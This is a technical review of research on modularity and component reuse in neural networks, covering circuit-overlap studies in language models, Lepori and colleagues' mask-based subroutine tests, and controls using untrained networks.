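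These results show more specialization than one might expect, but the size of the drop may overstate it. When a mask is trained on nine classes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training favours deleting any weight that pushes the output towards "airplane", even slightly. Some of the drop could come from this incentive rather than from the loss of dedicated airplane detectors. The drop was also 30 to 40 per cent smaller in a version of the simple network trained without dropout.

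### Why sharing might be hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle to reuse is routing, the work of bringing data to a module and sending the result to the right place. In double addition, a shared adder would need c and d to arrive at the same hidden units as a and b, encoded in the same way, and the network would then have to send each sum to its own set of outputs. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a signal also transform it, and only weights with a special structure would move the signal without changing what it encodes. Csordás and colleagues argue that training rarely finds such weights, so it is easier to build a second adder where the data already is.

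For example, the hand-edited network's hidden layers served both pairs, but its output weights were copies too, so it would have produced the same sum at both sets of outputs. To be useful, it would also need to track which pair it was adding.

The explanation fits the finding that sharing followed the location of inputs and outputs more closely than the similarity of the operations. Addition and multiplication, which use the same inputs and outputs, shared many weights at both ends of the network, whereas two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs shared few. But Csordás and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and much of the evidence also fits a simpler one, that training didn't penalise a second copy of an operation and the networks had plenty of room for one. On permuted MNIST, sharing rose when the network ran out of room. Lack of room can't explain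 how a network would solve the routing problem, however, and the two explanations are compatible.

In a transformer, attention does the routing. At each word, an attention head computes how relevant every earlier word is and copies information from the relevant ones. A transformer also applies the same weights at every word position, so one multiplier can compute a × b at one position and c × d at another. Csordás and colleagues thought that this didn't solve the problem. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. Some networks apply the same layer repeatedly, but their attention only brings data to the layer and can't direct it between modules inside the layer. Attention also copies information from a whole list of numbers at a time, while a module may need only part of the list. Csordás and colleagues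 trained transformers on two algorithmic datasets, and these generalized poorly, much as the LSTM did.

Part of this objection depends on the input format. In double addition, all four numbers enter as one list, and attention can't easily pick out two of them. In a language model, each number is normally one or more separate words, which attention can select individually. The objection about layers also applies to language models, because a model that has learned a function in layer 20 can't use those weights in layer 10. One would therefore expect transformers to reuse components when two tasks need the same step at a similar depth, and to duplicate them when the depths differ.

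### Reuse of attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave early evidence that transformers reuse components. It compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small language model. In the first, the prompt names Matthew and Robert, says that Robert gave away a ring, and stops before naming the recipient. The model should answer Matthew, the name that has appeared only once. In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one, which the model must copy from the list.

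Merullo and colleagues found the heads that matter for each task by replacing a head's output with its output on a different input and measuring how much the answer changed. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later heads, called mover heads, copy a word into the answer. Between these steps, the model uses inhibition heads in the name task to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and content-gathering heads in the colour task to point them towards the object in the question.

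The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78 per cent. Four of the others belonged only to the name task's circuit and three only to the colour task's, so the 78 per cent appears to be the intersection over union. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. As with neurons, two tasks could also use the same head through different weights.

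Their stronger evidence came from an intervention. GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads from the name task were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues made three of these heads attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent with no new mistakes, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as their account of the name task predicts. The inhibition heads can therefore work with the mover heads on a task for which the model doesn't normally use them well. This supports reuse more directly than a count of common heads because it shows a component doing the same job in a new setting.

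### Recombining circuits for string editing

Merullo and colleagues repaired one circuit with components from another. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested whether whole circuits can be merged. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit a sequence of symbols. Six of these take one sequence:

- *copy* returns the sequence unchanged;
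- *echo* adds a second copy of the last symbol;
- *repeat* writes the whole sequence twice;
- *reverse* writes it backwards;
- *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols;
- *shift* moves the first symbol to the end.

The other four take two sequences and either join them or delete one. The trained model solved 94 to 100 per cent of the one-sequence problems and 83 to 99.9 per cent of the two-sequence problems.

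Mondorf and colleagues then learned one mask per operation by continuous sparsification. Their masks cover the outputs of individual neurons in the attention and MLP blocks rather than the weights. Where the mask is zero, the neuron's output is replaced by its average over examples of the operation. This disturbs the network less than setting the output to zero, which produced less faithful circuits for the one-sequence operations. The task loss measures how much the masked network's predictions differ from the full model's. As a check, they applied the method to small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered the known circuits.

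Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoMins of around 0.60. Part of this overlap is due to chance. With the penalty Mondorf and colleagues used, the copy circuit keeps about 13 per cent of the neurons and the repeat circuit about 20 per cent. Two random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.09. Both circuits also draw heavily on the attention blocks that read the input sequence, and random sets concentrated in those blocks would overlap more.

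The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether one could do the other's task. Among the one-sequence circuits, reverse, swap and shift shared the most neurons but did badly on each other's tasks. The repeat circuit solved 90 per cent of copy problems and the echo circuit 83 per cent, but the copy circuit couldn't repeat or echo. The copy circuit is the smallest, and the larger circuits contain most of it, as one would expect if echo and repeat both used a common copying mechanism and added something to it.

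The choice of measure can also hide a failure. On swap problems, the copy circuit's predictions scored 0.64 out of 1 for agreement with the full model's. Swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so copying still gets the middle ones right. On the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers, the score was 0.01.

To merge two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every neuron that at least one of them kept. The table shows some of the results, as accuracy on the operation in the second column:

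| Circuits A and B | Operation tested | A alone | B alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Repeat, reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap, repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap, repeat | Shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |
| Swap, repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse, echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

Some merged circuits could do an operation that neither of their sources could do, which Mondorf and colleagues take as a sign of some modularity. But the full model can do all ten operations, and a merged circuit contains more of the full model than either source does. A circuit merged from the repeat and reverse circuits, for example, may have gained the ability to echo because it recovered some of the original echo circuit, not because repeating and reversing combine into echoing. Adding randomly chosen neurons to each source circuit, as many as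 merging adds, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The lost abilities are at least as informative. The merged swap and repeat circuit includes every neuron in the repeat circuit but can no longer repeat. If the circuits were independent modules, adding one shouldn't disable the other. The extra neurons may interfere, or the merged circuit may fail because it fills in its missing neurons with averages for one of the two circuits, which may not suit the other. Either way, what a circuit does depends partly on the neurons outside it, as Mondorf and colleagues also observe.

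### Reuse in recent language models

Recent studies of much larger models estimate the importance of components without training a mask. The usual method, attribution patching, runs the model on a problem and on a slightly changed version with a different answer. For each neuron, it then uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's output were replaced with its output on the changed version. The neurons with the largest estimated effects form the circuit.

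In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. The average overlap between two tasks was 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent across domains. Chance overlap would be about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than random sets would.

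Han and colleagues also replaced the outputs of one task's top neurons with those from the changed version and measured accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, and it couldn't do those tasks. These results are good evidence for specialization between broad domains and some reuse within them, but they don't show that a particular operation, such as adding, has only one set of neurons.

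Arithmetic written in different ways comes closer to double addition, because "2 + 5" and "two plus five" call for the same operation on differently encoded inputs. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums and differences in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They took the top 1 per cent of neurons in each format and compared the circuits for words with the circuit for digits:

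| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

For two sets of equal size, an IoU of 0.145 means that they share about a quarter of their neurons. This is far more overlap than expected by chance (an IoU of 0.005), but far less than if a single adder handled every format. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the trend in Italian could have arisen by chance. Each model was more often right on problems that engaged its digit circuit more strongly.

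In double addition, the network learned a second adder that worked perfectly. The language models, by contrast, usually answered wrongly when they moved away from the digit circuit, so low overlap may mean that they had no reliable method for sums in words, not that they had a second one. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap and accuracy go together, and that finding shared neurons doesn't show what those neurons compute.

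Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, drew a more favourable conclusion about reuse across formats. They identified circuits made of connections between components in five models and compared them across ten tasks. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were relatively similar. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and spelling it out in words used noticeably different circuits, so the operation mattered more than the input. These results may conflict less with those of de Varda and colleagues than they seem to. Kisako and colleagues used easier sums, and their two largest models solved 77 and 85 per cent of them in words. De Varda and colleagues' correlations would predict more overlap where models succeed in both formats.

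Kisako and colleagues also tested whether a circuit for one task could do another. They kept the signals on the circuit's connections and replaced all the others with signals from a changed input. Circuits for arithmetic mostly failed at grammar, and vice versa. Circuits for nested phrases and for expressions such as 6 + 2 * 5 also couldn't replace each other, although a model could have used one parser for both. In some other cases, circuits with few connections in common could do each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small number of connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks. IoU gives these connections no more weight than unimportant ones, so low overlap doesn't prove that circuits are independent.

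*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. As the circuits grow to include less important neurons, the overlap between all three formats rises to a peak and then falls. The most important neurons thus form a small common core, and lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one format. An IoU at a single cut-off can miss this pattern, and two studies with different cut-offs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

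High overlap can mislead too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of attention heads between a symbolic task and its natural-language version. But both tasks end in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might be weighing evidence in both or only producing the answer. The arithmetic networks have the same ambiguity, since addition and multiplication overlapped most at the inputs and outputs. Telling these possibilities apart requires tasks that share an operation but not an answer format.

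## Finding separate subnetworks inside one compositional task

The networks that learned to add and multiply were trained on each operation separately, but a network that learns Inside-Contact is never trained on Inside or Contact alone. Training scores only its answer to the whole puzzle, so the network could do well without separating the two. Lepori and colleagues looked for this separation in three visual tasks and two language tasks.

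### The puzzles

The visual tasks extend Compositional Visual Relations (CVR), a benchmark that Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*. Every CVR problem is an odd-one-out task. The images contain randomly generated closed outlines, so memorising a fixed set of shapes doesn't help. Zerroug and colleagues built 103 rules from nine elementary relations, including size, colour and position.

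Lepori and colleagues used Inside, Contact and a third relation, Number, which concerns how many shapes an image contains. Pairing them gives three compositional rules: Inside-Contact, Inside-Number and Number-Contact.

The odd-one-out format doesn't label images "inside" or "touching", so the network has to work out which property matters from the answers alone. Zerroug and colleagues point out that because many features vary at random, three images might happen to share a colour that the fourth lacks, and a network that has learned several rules could pick the wrong odd one out. They gave such networks an extra input that identified the rule. Lepori and colleagues train each base model on one rule, so it can learn to ignore colour.

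For Inside-Contact, an image belongs to one of four kinds, depending on whether one shape is inside the other and whether the shapes touch. The experiment uses different mixtures of these kinds at each step:

| Step | The three matching images | The odd image |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Inside and touching | Any of the other three kinds |
| Training the Inside mask | Inside, touching or not | Not inside, touching or not |
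| Testing on Inside cases | Inside and touching | Touching but not inside |
| Testing on Contact cases | Inside and touching | Inside but not touching |

### Training the base model

The base model computes a vector for each of the four images and answers by comparing them. Training makes the vectors for images that follow the whole rule more similar and pushes the odd image's vector away from them. A network that has learned only half the rule can do fairly well. If it detects Contact perfectly but ignores Inside, and the three kinds of odd image are equally common, it finds the odd image whenever that image lacks Contact, which is two-thirds of the time. Otherwise it has to guess and is right a quarter of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent.

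One of the ResNet50 base models that Lepori and colleagues trained reached only 75.9 per cent accuracy. A footnote in their paper puts every model above 99 per cent, but their table of results contradicts it. The network may have learned only one subroutine, or it may be unreliable at both. Because it may not have both, searching it for two separate subroutines tells us much less than searching a network that solves the task.

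Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, never learned the tasks. Zerroug and colleagues had seen the same weakness. After training on 1,000 problems for a single rule, their ResNet-50, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, averaged 44.8 per cent. A vision transformer of similar size averaged 35.1 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent. With pretraining and 10,000 problems for each rule, the transformer reached 81.6 per cent when it learned the rules jointly, against 93.1 per cent for the ResNet. Vision transformers can therefore learn many puzzles of this kind, but they seem to need more help than convolutional networks.

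Because of this failure, Lepori and colleagues' positive results for images come only from convolutional networks. Their results for language come only from a transformer, so any difference between the two domains could be due to the kind of data or the kind of network.

### Training the Inside mask

Once the base model has learned the rule, Lepori and colleagues freeze its weights and learn a mask by continuous sparsification. To solve the mask-training puzzles for Inside, the masked model must treat two images as alike because both show one shape inside the other, even though the shapes touch in only one of them. The base model never had to do this.

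A simple calculation shows how badly the unmasked network could do on these puzzles. Assume that its output registers only whether an image follows the whole rule, and that touching is a coin flip for every image. The odd image never follows the whole rule, because neither shape in it is inside the other. The result depends on how many of the other three images touch:

| Matching images that touch | How often | What the network does | Accuracy |
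|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | Picks the odd image | 100% |
| 2 | 3/8 | Guesses between two images | 50% |
| 1 | 3/8 | Picks the one image that follows the whole rule | 0% |
| 0 | 1/8 | Guesses among four images | 25% |

The overall accuracy is about 34 per cent. Lepori and colleagues accept a mask setting only if the subnetwork reaches 90 per cent, so a mask that only preserves the base model's final judgment fails. The mask has to remove the weights through which Contact affects the output while still letting Inside affect it.

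The same calculation helps interpret a behavioural result for CVR. Zerroug and colleagues took networks that had learned compositional rules to above 80 per cent accuracy and tested them on the elementary rules without further training. They reasoned that a network that relies on compositionality should already be able to solve the simpler puzzles, but both the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer did worse on them. They concluded that the networks don't use compositionality to learn the components of a task efficiently.

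That conclusion is about behaviour, so the network could still contain separate detectors. A network with an Inside detector and a Contact detector would also fail the elementary Inside puzzles if only the combination of the two reached its output. Masking can find such a detector because it changes which signals reach the output. However, the mask is itself trained, so a network that passes the masking test has been helped by additional training that the networks in the behavioural test didn't have.

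### Two sets of test puzzles

Lepori and colleagues don't test the masked network on more puzzles of the kind used to train the mask. They use the base model's definition of a matching image, which is one that follows the whole rule.

The reason is clearest for the ablated model. Suppose we delete the Inside subnetwork and want to know whether the model can still compute Contact. If we used Contact puzzles in which some of the touching shapes were inside each other and others weren't, the ablated model might fail either because the deletion damaged Contact or because the base model never learned to treat those images as alike. If the matching images all follow the whole rule instead, a base model that has learned the rule can solve both test sets, so a drop in accuracy must come from the deletion.

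The test sets leave out puzzles in which the odd image breaks both parts of the rule. A network with a detector for either part could solve these, so they can't show which detector it has.

### Accuracy differences and the 25 per cent floor

Lepori and colleagues raise any accuracy below 25 per cent to 25 before subtracting a network's accuracy on the other subroutine from its accuracy on the mask's own subroutine. A network that has lost an ability should guess and be right a quarter of the time, but it can do worse. If the odd image has a middling value on an irrelevant feature, such as size, a network that responds to size will keep choosing one of the other images. An accuracy of 5 per cent then reflects a consistent bias, so counting it as a greater loss of the subroutine than 25 per cent would be misleading.

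For example, if an Inside subnetwork gets 95 per cent of Inside cases and 10 per cent of Contact cases right, the difference is 70 percentage points instead of 85. If an ablated model gets 8 per cent of Inside cases and 20 per cent of Contact cases right, the difference is zero instead of −12, since the network can't do either task. The floor is a conservative choice because it can shrink a difference but never enlarge it, and it keeps every difference between −75 and 75 points.

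### Results for the visual rules

Lepori and colleagues ran the tests on ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, which has the same depth but more channels in its layers. They trained three ResNet50 networks from scratch for each of the three rules, and each rule has two subroutines, so there are 18 cases for this setup.

For every task and architecture, subnetworks did significantly better on the subroutine their mask was trained on than on the task's other subroutine. For example, a mask trained on Inside gave a subnetwork that was better at Inside than at Contact.

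The ablation differences were also often, but not always, significant. Accordingly, the paper's abstract says that models "oftentimes" solve subroutines in modular subnetworks that can be removed while other subnetworks keep working.

The subnetwork test unsurprisingly gave the more consistent result, because mask training directly rewards a subnetwork for responding to Inside and ignoring Contact. Lepori and colleagues therefore also trained masks on untrained networks as a control. Mask training doesn't reward the ablated model, so the ablated model's accuracy on Contact is better evidence about how the base model works, although the researchers did consult the ablation gap when they chose their mask settings.

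Successfully ablating each subnetwork in turn gives stronger evidence than ablating only one. If removing the Inside subnetwork harms Inside and spares Contact, Inside might just be easier to damage. That explanation fails if removing the Contact subnetwork harms Contact and spares Inside. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes it as the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery. An Inside-Contact network meets this standard if it passes the ablation test for both masks.

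### The mixed case of Number and Contact

In the ResNet50 networks trained on Number-Contact, the ablation evidence supported a separate subnetwork for Contact but not for Number. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network computes Contact in a small, modular subnetwork and Number more diffusely.

Their own figures for subnetwork size don't fit this explanation well. In one network, the sizes were as follows:

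| | Contact | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the mask covers | 19.4 million | 27.9 million |
| Weights that the mask keeps | 8.06 million | 0.26 million |
| Share of the covered weights | 42% | 0.9% |
| Earlier weights that the mask leaves intact | 8.5 million | none |
| All weights available to the subnetwork | 16.6 million | 0.26 million |

The Number mask covers the whole network, whereas the Contact mask covers only the last stage and the output layers. The Contact subnetwork keeps about 31 times as many of the masked weights as the Number subnetwork. It also uses all the earlier layers, so it can use about 59 per cent of the network. "Small" therefore describes the Number subnetwork much better than the Contact subnetwork.

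The true Contact subnetwork could be smaller than 8 million weights, because the starting score may have left many weights in the mask that Contact doesn't need. But nothing in the table suggests that it is small.

"Diffuse" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a single computation of Number needs weights spread throughout the network, which is hard to reconcile with a subnetwork that performs Number with less than 1 per cent of the weights. It could also mean that many different sets of weights can each compute Number, so the network could still compute it after one set was deleted. Number may be especially easy to compute in several ways, because an image with more shapes usually also contains more outline, and many features of an image network respond to outlines.

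The ablated model can be about equally accurate on Number and Contact cases for two reasons. If the network has spare ways to compute Number, the ablated model should still solve Number cases. If Number and Contact share weights, it should fail on both. Distinguishing the two requires both accuracies, not just their difference.

Number and Contact may also be separate in a way that no mask can expose. Suppose the activity of unit A is Number plus Contact, and the activity of unit B is Number minus Contact. Removing either unit damages both kinds of information. But the sum of the two activities is twice Number, and A's activity minus B's is twice Contact. The network holds the two quantities separately, but in combinations of units rather than in individual ones.

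Saha and colleagues look for such combinations by learning a transformation of a network's activity. They compare three kinds. The strictest only sorts the units into groups. The next can rotate the activity, which allows for mixtures like those in units A and B. The most flexible can also use directions that aren't at right angles. They then set the part of the transformed activity associated with one function to zero, reverse the transformation, and measure what the network can still do.

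They tested this on recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. In one of the tasks, the network has to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In another, it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues scored how cleanly each method separated the two, with higher scores for damage to one task that spared the other:

| Method | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
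|---|---|---|
| Dividing up units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are two formulas for turning a unit's input into its output. In the tanh networks, removing units gave no separation, and a search for a better division of the units reached only 0.08. But after a rotation, removing part of the activity selectively harmed one task.

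Masks over individual weights differ from divisions of units, but they are also tied to the network's existing wiring and can't mix one weight with another. Failing to find a Number subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't compute Number separately. A more general transformation can find a separation more easily, but that makes the separation weaker evidence, and Saha and colleagues train theirs to make each part sufficient for its own task. They measure the effect of removal on new data, but the question about untrained networks applies to their method too. Their recurrent networks are also very different from a ResNet50 that processes images of shapes.

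### Agreement between words

For the language tasks, Lepori and colleagues used the transformer BERT-Small. The puzzles contain four sentences instead of four images. In the subject-verb task, the subroutines determine whether the subject and the verb are singular or plural. In the reflexive-pronoun task, they do the same for the subject and a pronoun such as "himself" or "themselves".

A rule can require both a singular subject and a singular verb. "The pilot near the gardeners waves" follows this rule. "The pilots near the gardeners waves" breaks only the subject part, and "The pilot near the gardeners wave" breaks only the verb part. The last two sentences play the same role as the images that fail only on Inside or only on Contact.

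In language tasks, a network could work without either separate subroutines or templates. Both of the broken sentences are ungrammatical, so a network could reject them by checking whether the subject and verb agree, without having a reusable representation of whether the subject is singular. This would still be a sophisticated way to solve those cases. But removing the weights that make the comparison would damage performance on both kinds of sentence, so the ablation test would count the network as lacking separate subroutines.

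The rule differs from grammatical agreement. "The pilots near the gardeners wave" has a plural subject and a plural verb, so it is grammatical but fails the rule. Agreement is a relation between two words, whereas the rule requires two facts that a network can check one at a time. The rule suits the ablation test, but success on it doesn't show how a network would compute agreement.

The subnetwork differences were also significant in the language tasks, and the ablation differences often were. BERT-Small therefore often had weights that responded to the subject's number and that Lepori and colleagues could remove with little effect on the network's response to the verb or pronoun. Transformers can apparently learn this kind of separation, although Lepori and colleagues could not test for it on images with vision transformers.

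It is less clear what the subject subnetwork computes. Lepori and colleagues note in an appendix that the subject is always the second word of the sentence. A network can therefore check whether the second word is singular without working out which noun is the subject. It can ignore any later noun, such as "gardeners" in the examples above. This shortcut is readily available to BERT, which receives the position of every word.

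The two strategies would give different answers on a sentence such as "The gardeners' pilot waves", where the second word is plural but the subject, "pilot", is singular. A network that had learned to identify subjects would accept the sentence as having a singular subject, and a network that relied on the second word would not.

This doesn't undermine the claim about structure, because "Is the second word singular?" and "Is the verb singular?" are still different operations, and a network that computes them in separable weights has split its task. It does considerably weaken the claim about syntax, because none of the sentences required a subroutine for finding a sentence's subject and determining its number, so the results can't show that BERT-Small contains one. The visual tasks have a milder version of this problem, since a network may also use cues that merely accompany the intended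 relation, such as the total amount of outline for Number.

### The effect of pretraining

Engineers pretrain most networks in use today on a large, general dataset before training them on a specific task. Lepori and colleagues repeated their experiments with pretrained versions of ResNet50 and BERT-Small to see whether pretraining makes a network more likely to split a task into parts.

In language, the pretrained BERT-Small models showed the predicted pattern more consistently than the models trained from scratch. In vision, pretraining had no visible effect on modularity.

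The language result may be due to BERT having already learned the parts of the task in pretraining. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and knowing whether the subject is singular helps it choose between "waves" and "wave". A pretrained model can therefore bring separate information about nouns and verbs to the agreement task, whereas a model trained from scratch has to learn which words are singular from the puzzles. Image pretraining gives a model no equally direct reason to represent whether two outlines touch.

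The pretraining may still have been useful in vision despite its lack of effect on modularity there, because a network can become more accurate without its solution becoming more modular. Zerroug and colleagues pretrained their own networks on a million unlabelled CVR images. After training on 1,000 problems for a single rule, the pretrained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 67.7 per cent, up from 44.8 without pretraining, and the vision transformer had 65.5, up from 35.1. Lepori and colleagues tested different networks, but the comparison shows that image pretraining can make these puzzles much easier to learn.

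Two of the pretrained models failed to learn the base pronoun task, which complicates the result for language. This is odd, because pretraining should have made the task easier, and the failure may have more to do with the training settings than with what the models had learned in pretraining. It leaves fewer usable networks for the comparison. Leaving out the failed models may also make pretrained models look more uniform than they are, since we don't know how the failed ones would have solved the task.

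A later comparison of language and vision points in a similar direction but uses a different criterion. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) divided trained classifiers into smaller components and tested whether the components together reproduced the original network's decisions. They focused on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the predicted class. They argue that two networks can have similar test accuracy and still disagree about these inputs.

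The definition requires the recombined components to disagree with the original network on at most a small share of the inputs near the boundary. It also requires each component to be smaller than the original and to overlap with the others only up to a set limit. Without this second requirement, several copies of the whole network would count as a perfect decomposition. Language transformers largely met the definition, while convolutional networks and vision transformers often failed it.

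Lee and colleagues tested transformers on both kinds of data, so the contrast is less likely to come from the architecture alone. However, their components correspond to classes the network predicts, not to steps in computing an answer. A classifier could divide neatly into one part per class even if every part matched templates. A network with separate Inside and Contact detectors might also change its borderline decisions when it is divided by class.

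## Controls: what a mask can find by itself

Untrained networks also contain subnetworks that perform tasks well above chance, so finding a subnetwork that solves Inside cases doesn't show that training produced that ability. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, applied masks to networks with random weights. The masked networks reached 86 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 41 per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing on either.

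Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every random weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30 per cent in each layer, and trained only the scores:

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
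| Subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Trained ResNet-50 | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Subnetwork of an untrained ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 68.6% |

The two untrained networks have nearly the same architectures as the image networks in which Lepori and colleagues looked for Inside and Contact.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of resembling a good trained network closely enough to perform as well, the probability that none of S subnetworks does is about (1 − q)^S. With q at one in a million and S at ten million, that is about 0.00005. The formula is only approximate because it treats subnetworks as independent even though they share weights. But S doubles with every weight added to the network, and a ResNet50 has more than 20 million weights.

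The experiments fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights, where there are the most ways to choose them. Wider networks did better even when the mask kept the same number of weights. Without a mask, the network's output was random, so the ability came from the choice of weights. Learning a mask is a kind of training, so a successful mask may show only that this training worked.

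### The same mask training on untrained networks

Lepori and colleagues repeated their mask training on networks with random weights, and these untrained networks could also pass the subnetwork test. In ResNet50, the gap between a subnetwork's accuracy on its own subroutine and on the other did not differ significantly (at the 5 per cent level) between trained and untrained networks for any of the six subroutines. In BERT-Small, the gap differed significantly for three of four subroutines, but the sign of the statistic suggests that it was larger in the untrained networks. The subnetwork test is therefore poor evidence about what a network learned from its task.

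The ablation test gave a different result. When Lepori and colleagues removed the subnetworks from untrained ResNet50s, accuracy fell to chance on both subroutines, so there was no gap between them. Untrained BERT-Small models often still did well on the subroutine whose subnetwork was missing and badly on the other, which is the opposite of what separate parts would produce. Lepori and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

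The table shows whether the ablation gap in trained networks differed significantly from zero and from the gap in untrained networks:

| Network and rule | Subroutine | Differs from zero | Differs from untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Inside | No | No |
| | Contact | No | No |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Inside | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
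| | Number | No | No |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| | Verb | No | Yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and pronoun | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the six ResNet50 subroutines differ from the control. Neither subroutine of Inside-Contact, the paper's main illustration, differs from it, although one of the three base models for that rule had not learned the task properly.

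All four BERT-Small subroutines differ from the control, but for Verb this difference does not establish a separate subnetwork. Verb's ablation gap is not significantly different from zero, and it differs from the control largely because the gap in untrained models was in the opposite direction from the one a separate subnetwork would produce.

Lepori and colleagues report no such comparison for Wide ResNet50. Its ablation gap differed significantly from zero for two of six subroutines, both Contact.

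Each rule has only three base models, so all these tests use very small samples, and masks from the same base model are not independent. The analysis groups results by base model to account for this dependence, but such corrections tend to overstate significance when there are so few groups.

For ResNet50, the control is also weaker than it sounds, because an ablated model passes only if it can still do the other subroutine, and an untrained network could do neither to begin with. The control does show that mask training doesn't produce an ablation gap by itself. A trained network that solves the puzzles by matching templates would be a more demanding control, but it would be hard to build one and be sure that it worked that way.

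### Choosing settings by the ablation result

Lepori and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for the trained networks and selected among them by the ablation gap. They reused the selected settings for the control, instead of searching again, to keep the two conditions as comparable as possible. They don't discuss how this affects the comparison, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their description of the procedure.

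The trained networks' result is the best of 24 attempts with different settings, while the untrained networks' result comes from one attempt with settings chosen for a different network. Suppose the gap varies randomly across settings, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 24 would typically show a gap of about 10 points in the expected direction, even if the network had no separate parts.

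Retraining the masks with the chosen settings and testing them on new puzzles removes some of this bias. But a gap can recur for reasons unrelated to separate parts. For example, a setting that produces large masks might always do more damage to the more fragile subroutine.

Searching for good settings only on trained networks may be enough to show that a particular network contains a separable subnetwork. Showing that training makes networks more separable than they were at random initialization requires an equal search on the untrained networks. For ResNet50, that search would probably have changed little, since the untrained networks had no accuracy left after ablation under the settings tried. For BERT-Small, it could have changed more, because the untrained models kept some abilities after ablation, and other settings might have given a gap in the expected direction.

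At the paper's rate of one hour per mask, searching again for the ResNet50 and BERT-Small controls would have taken about 1,000 GPU hours, less than half of what the original search used.

Inside-Contact and the Number half of Number-Contact failed the ablation test even though the researchers had chosen, from 24 combinations, the settings that made passing most likely. A poor choice among those combinations is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although a setting outside that range might still have worked.

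### Overlap between the masks

Lepori and colleagues also compared the masks directly in one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number, the rule for which both subroutines passed the ablation test. They picked this network because the masks for both subroutines covered the same layers, which made them easy to compare. They trained three masks for each subroutine and calculated the IoU in each layer:

| Masks compared | IoU in the ten convolutional layers | IoU in the two output layers |
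|---|---|---|
| The three Inside masks | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| The three Number masks | 0.13 to 0.37 | 0.52 and 0.41 |
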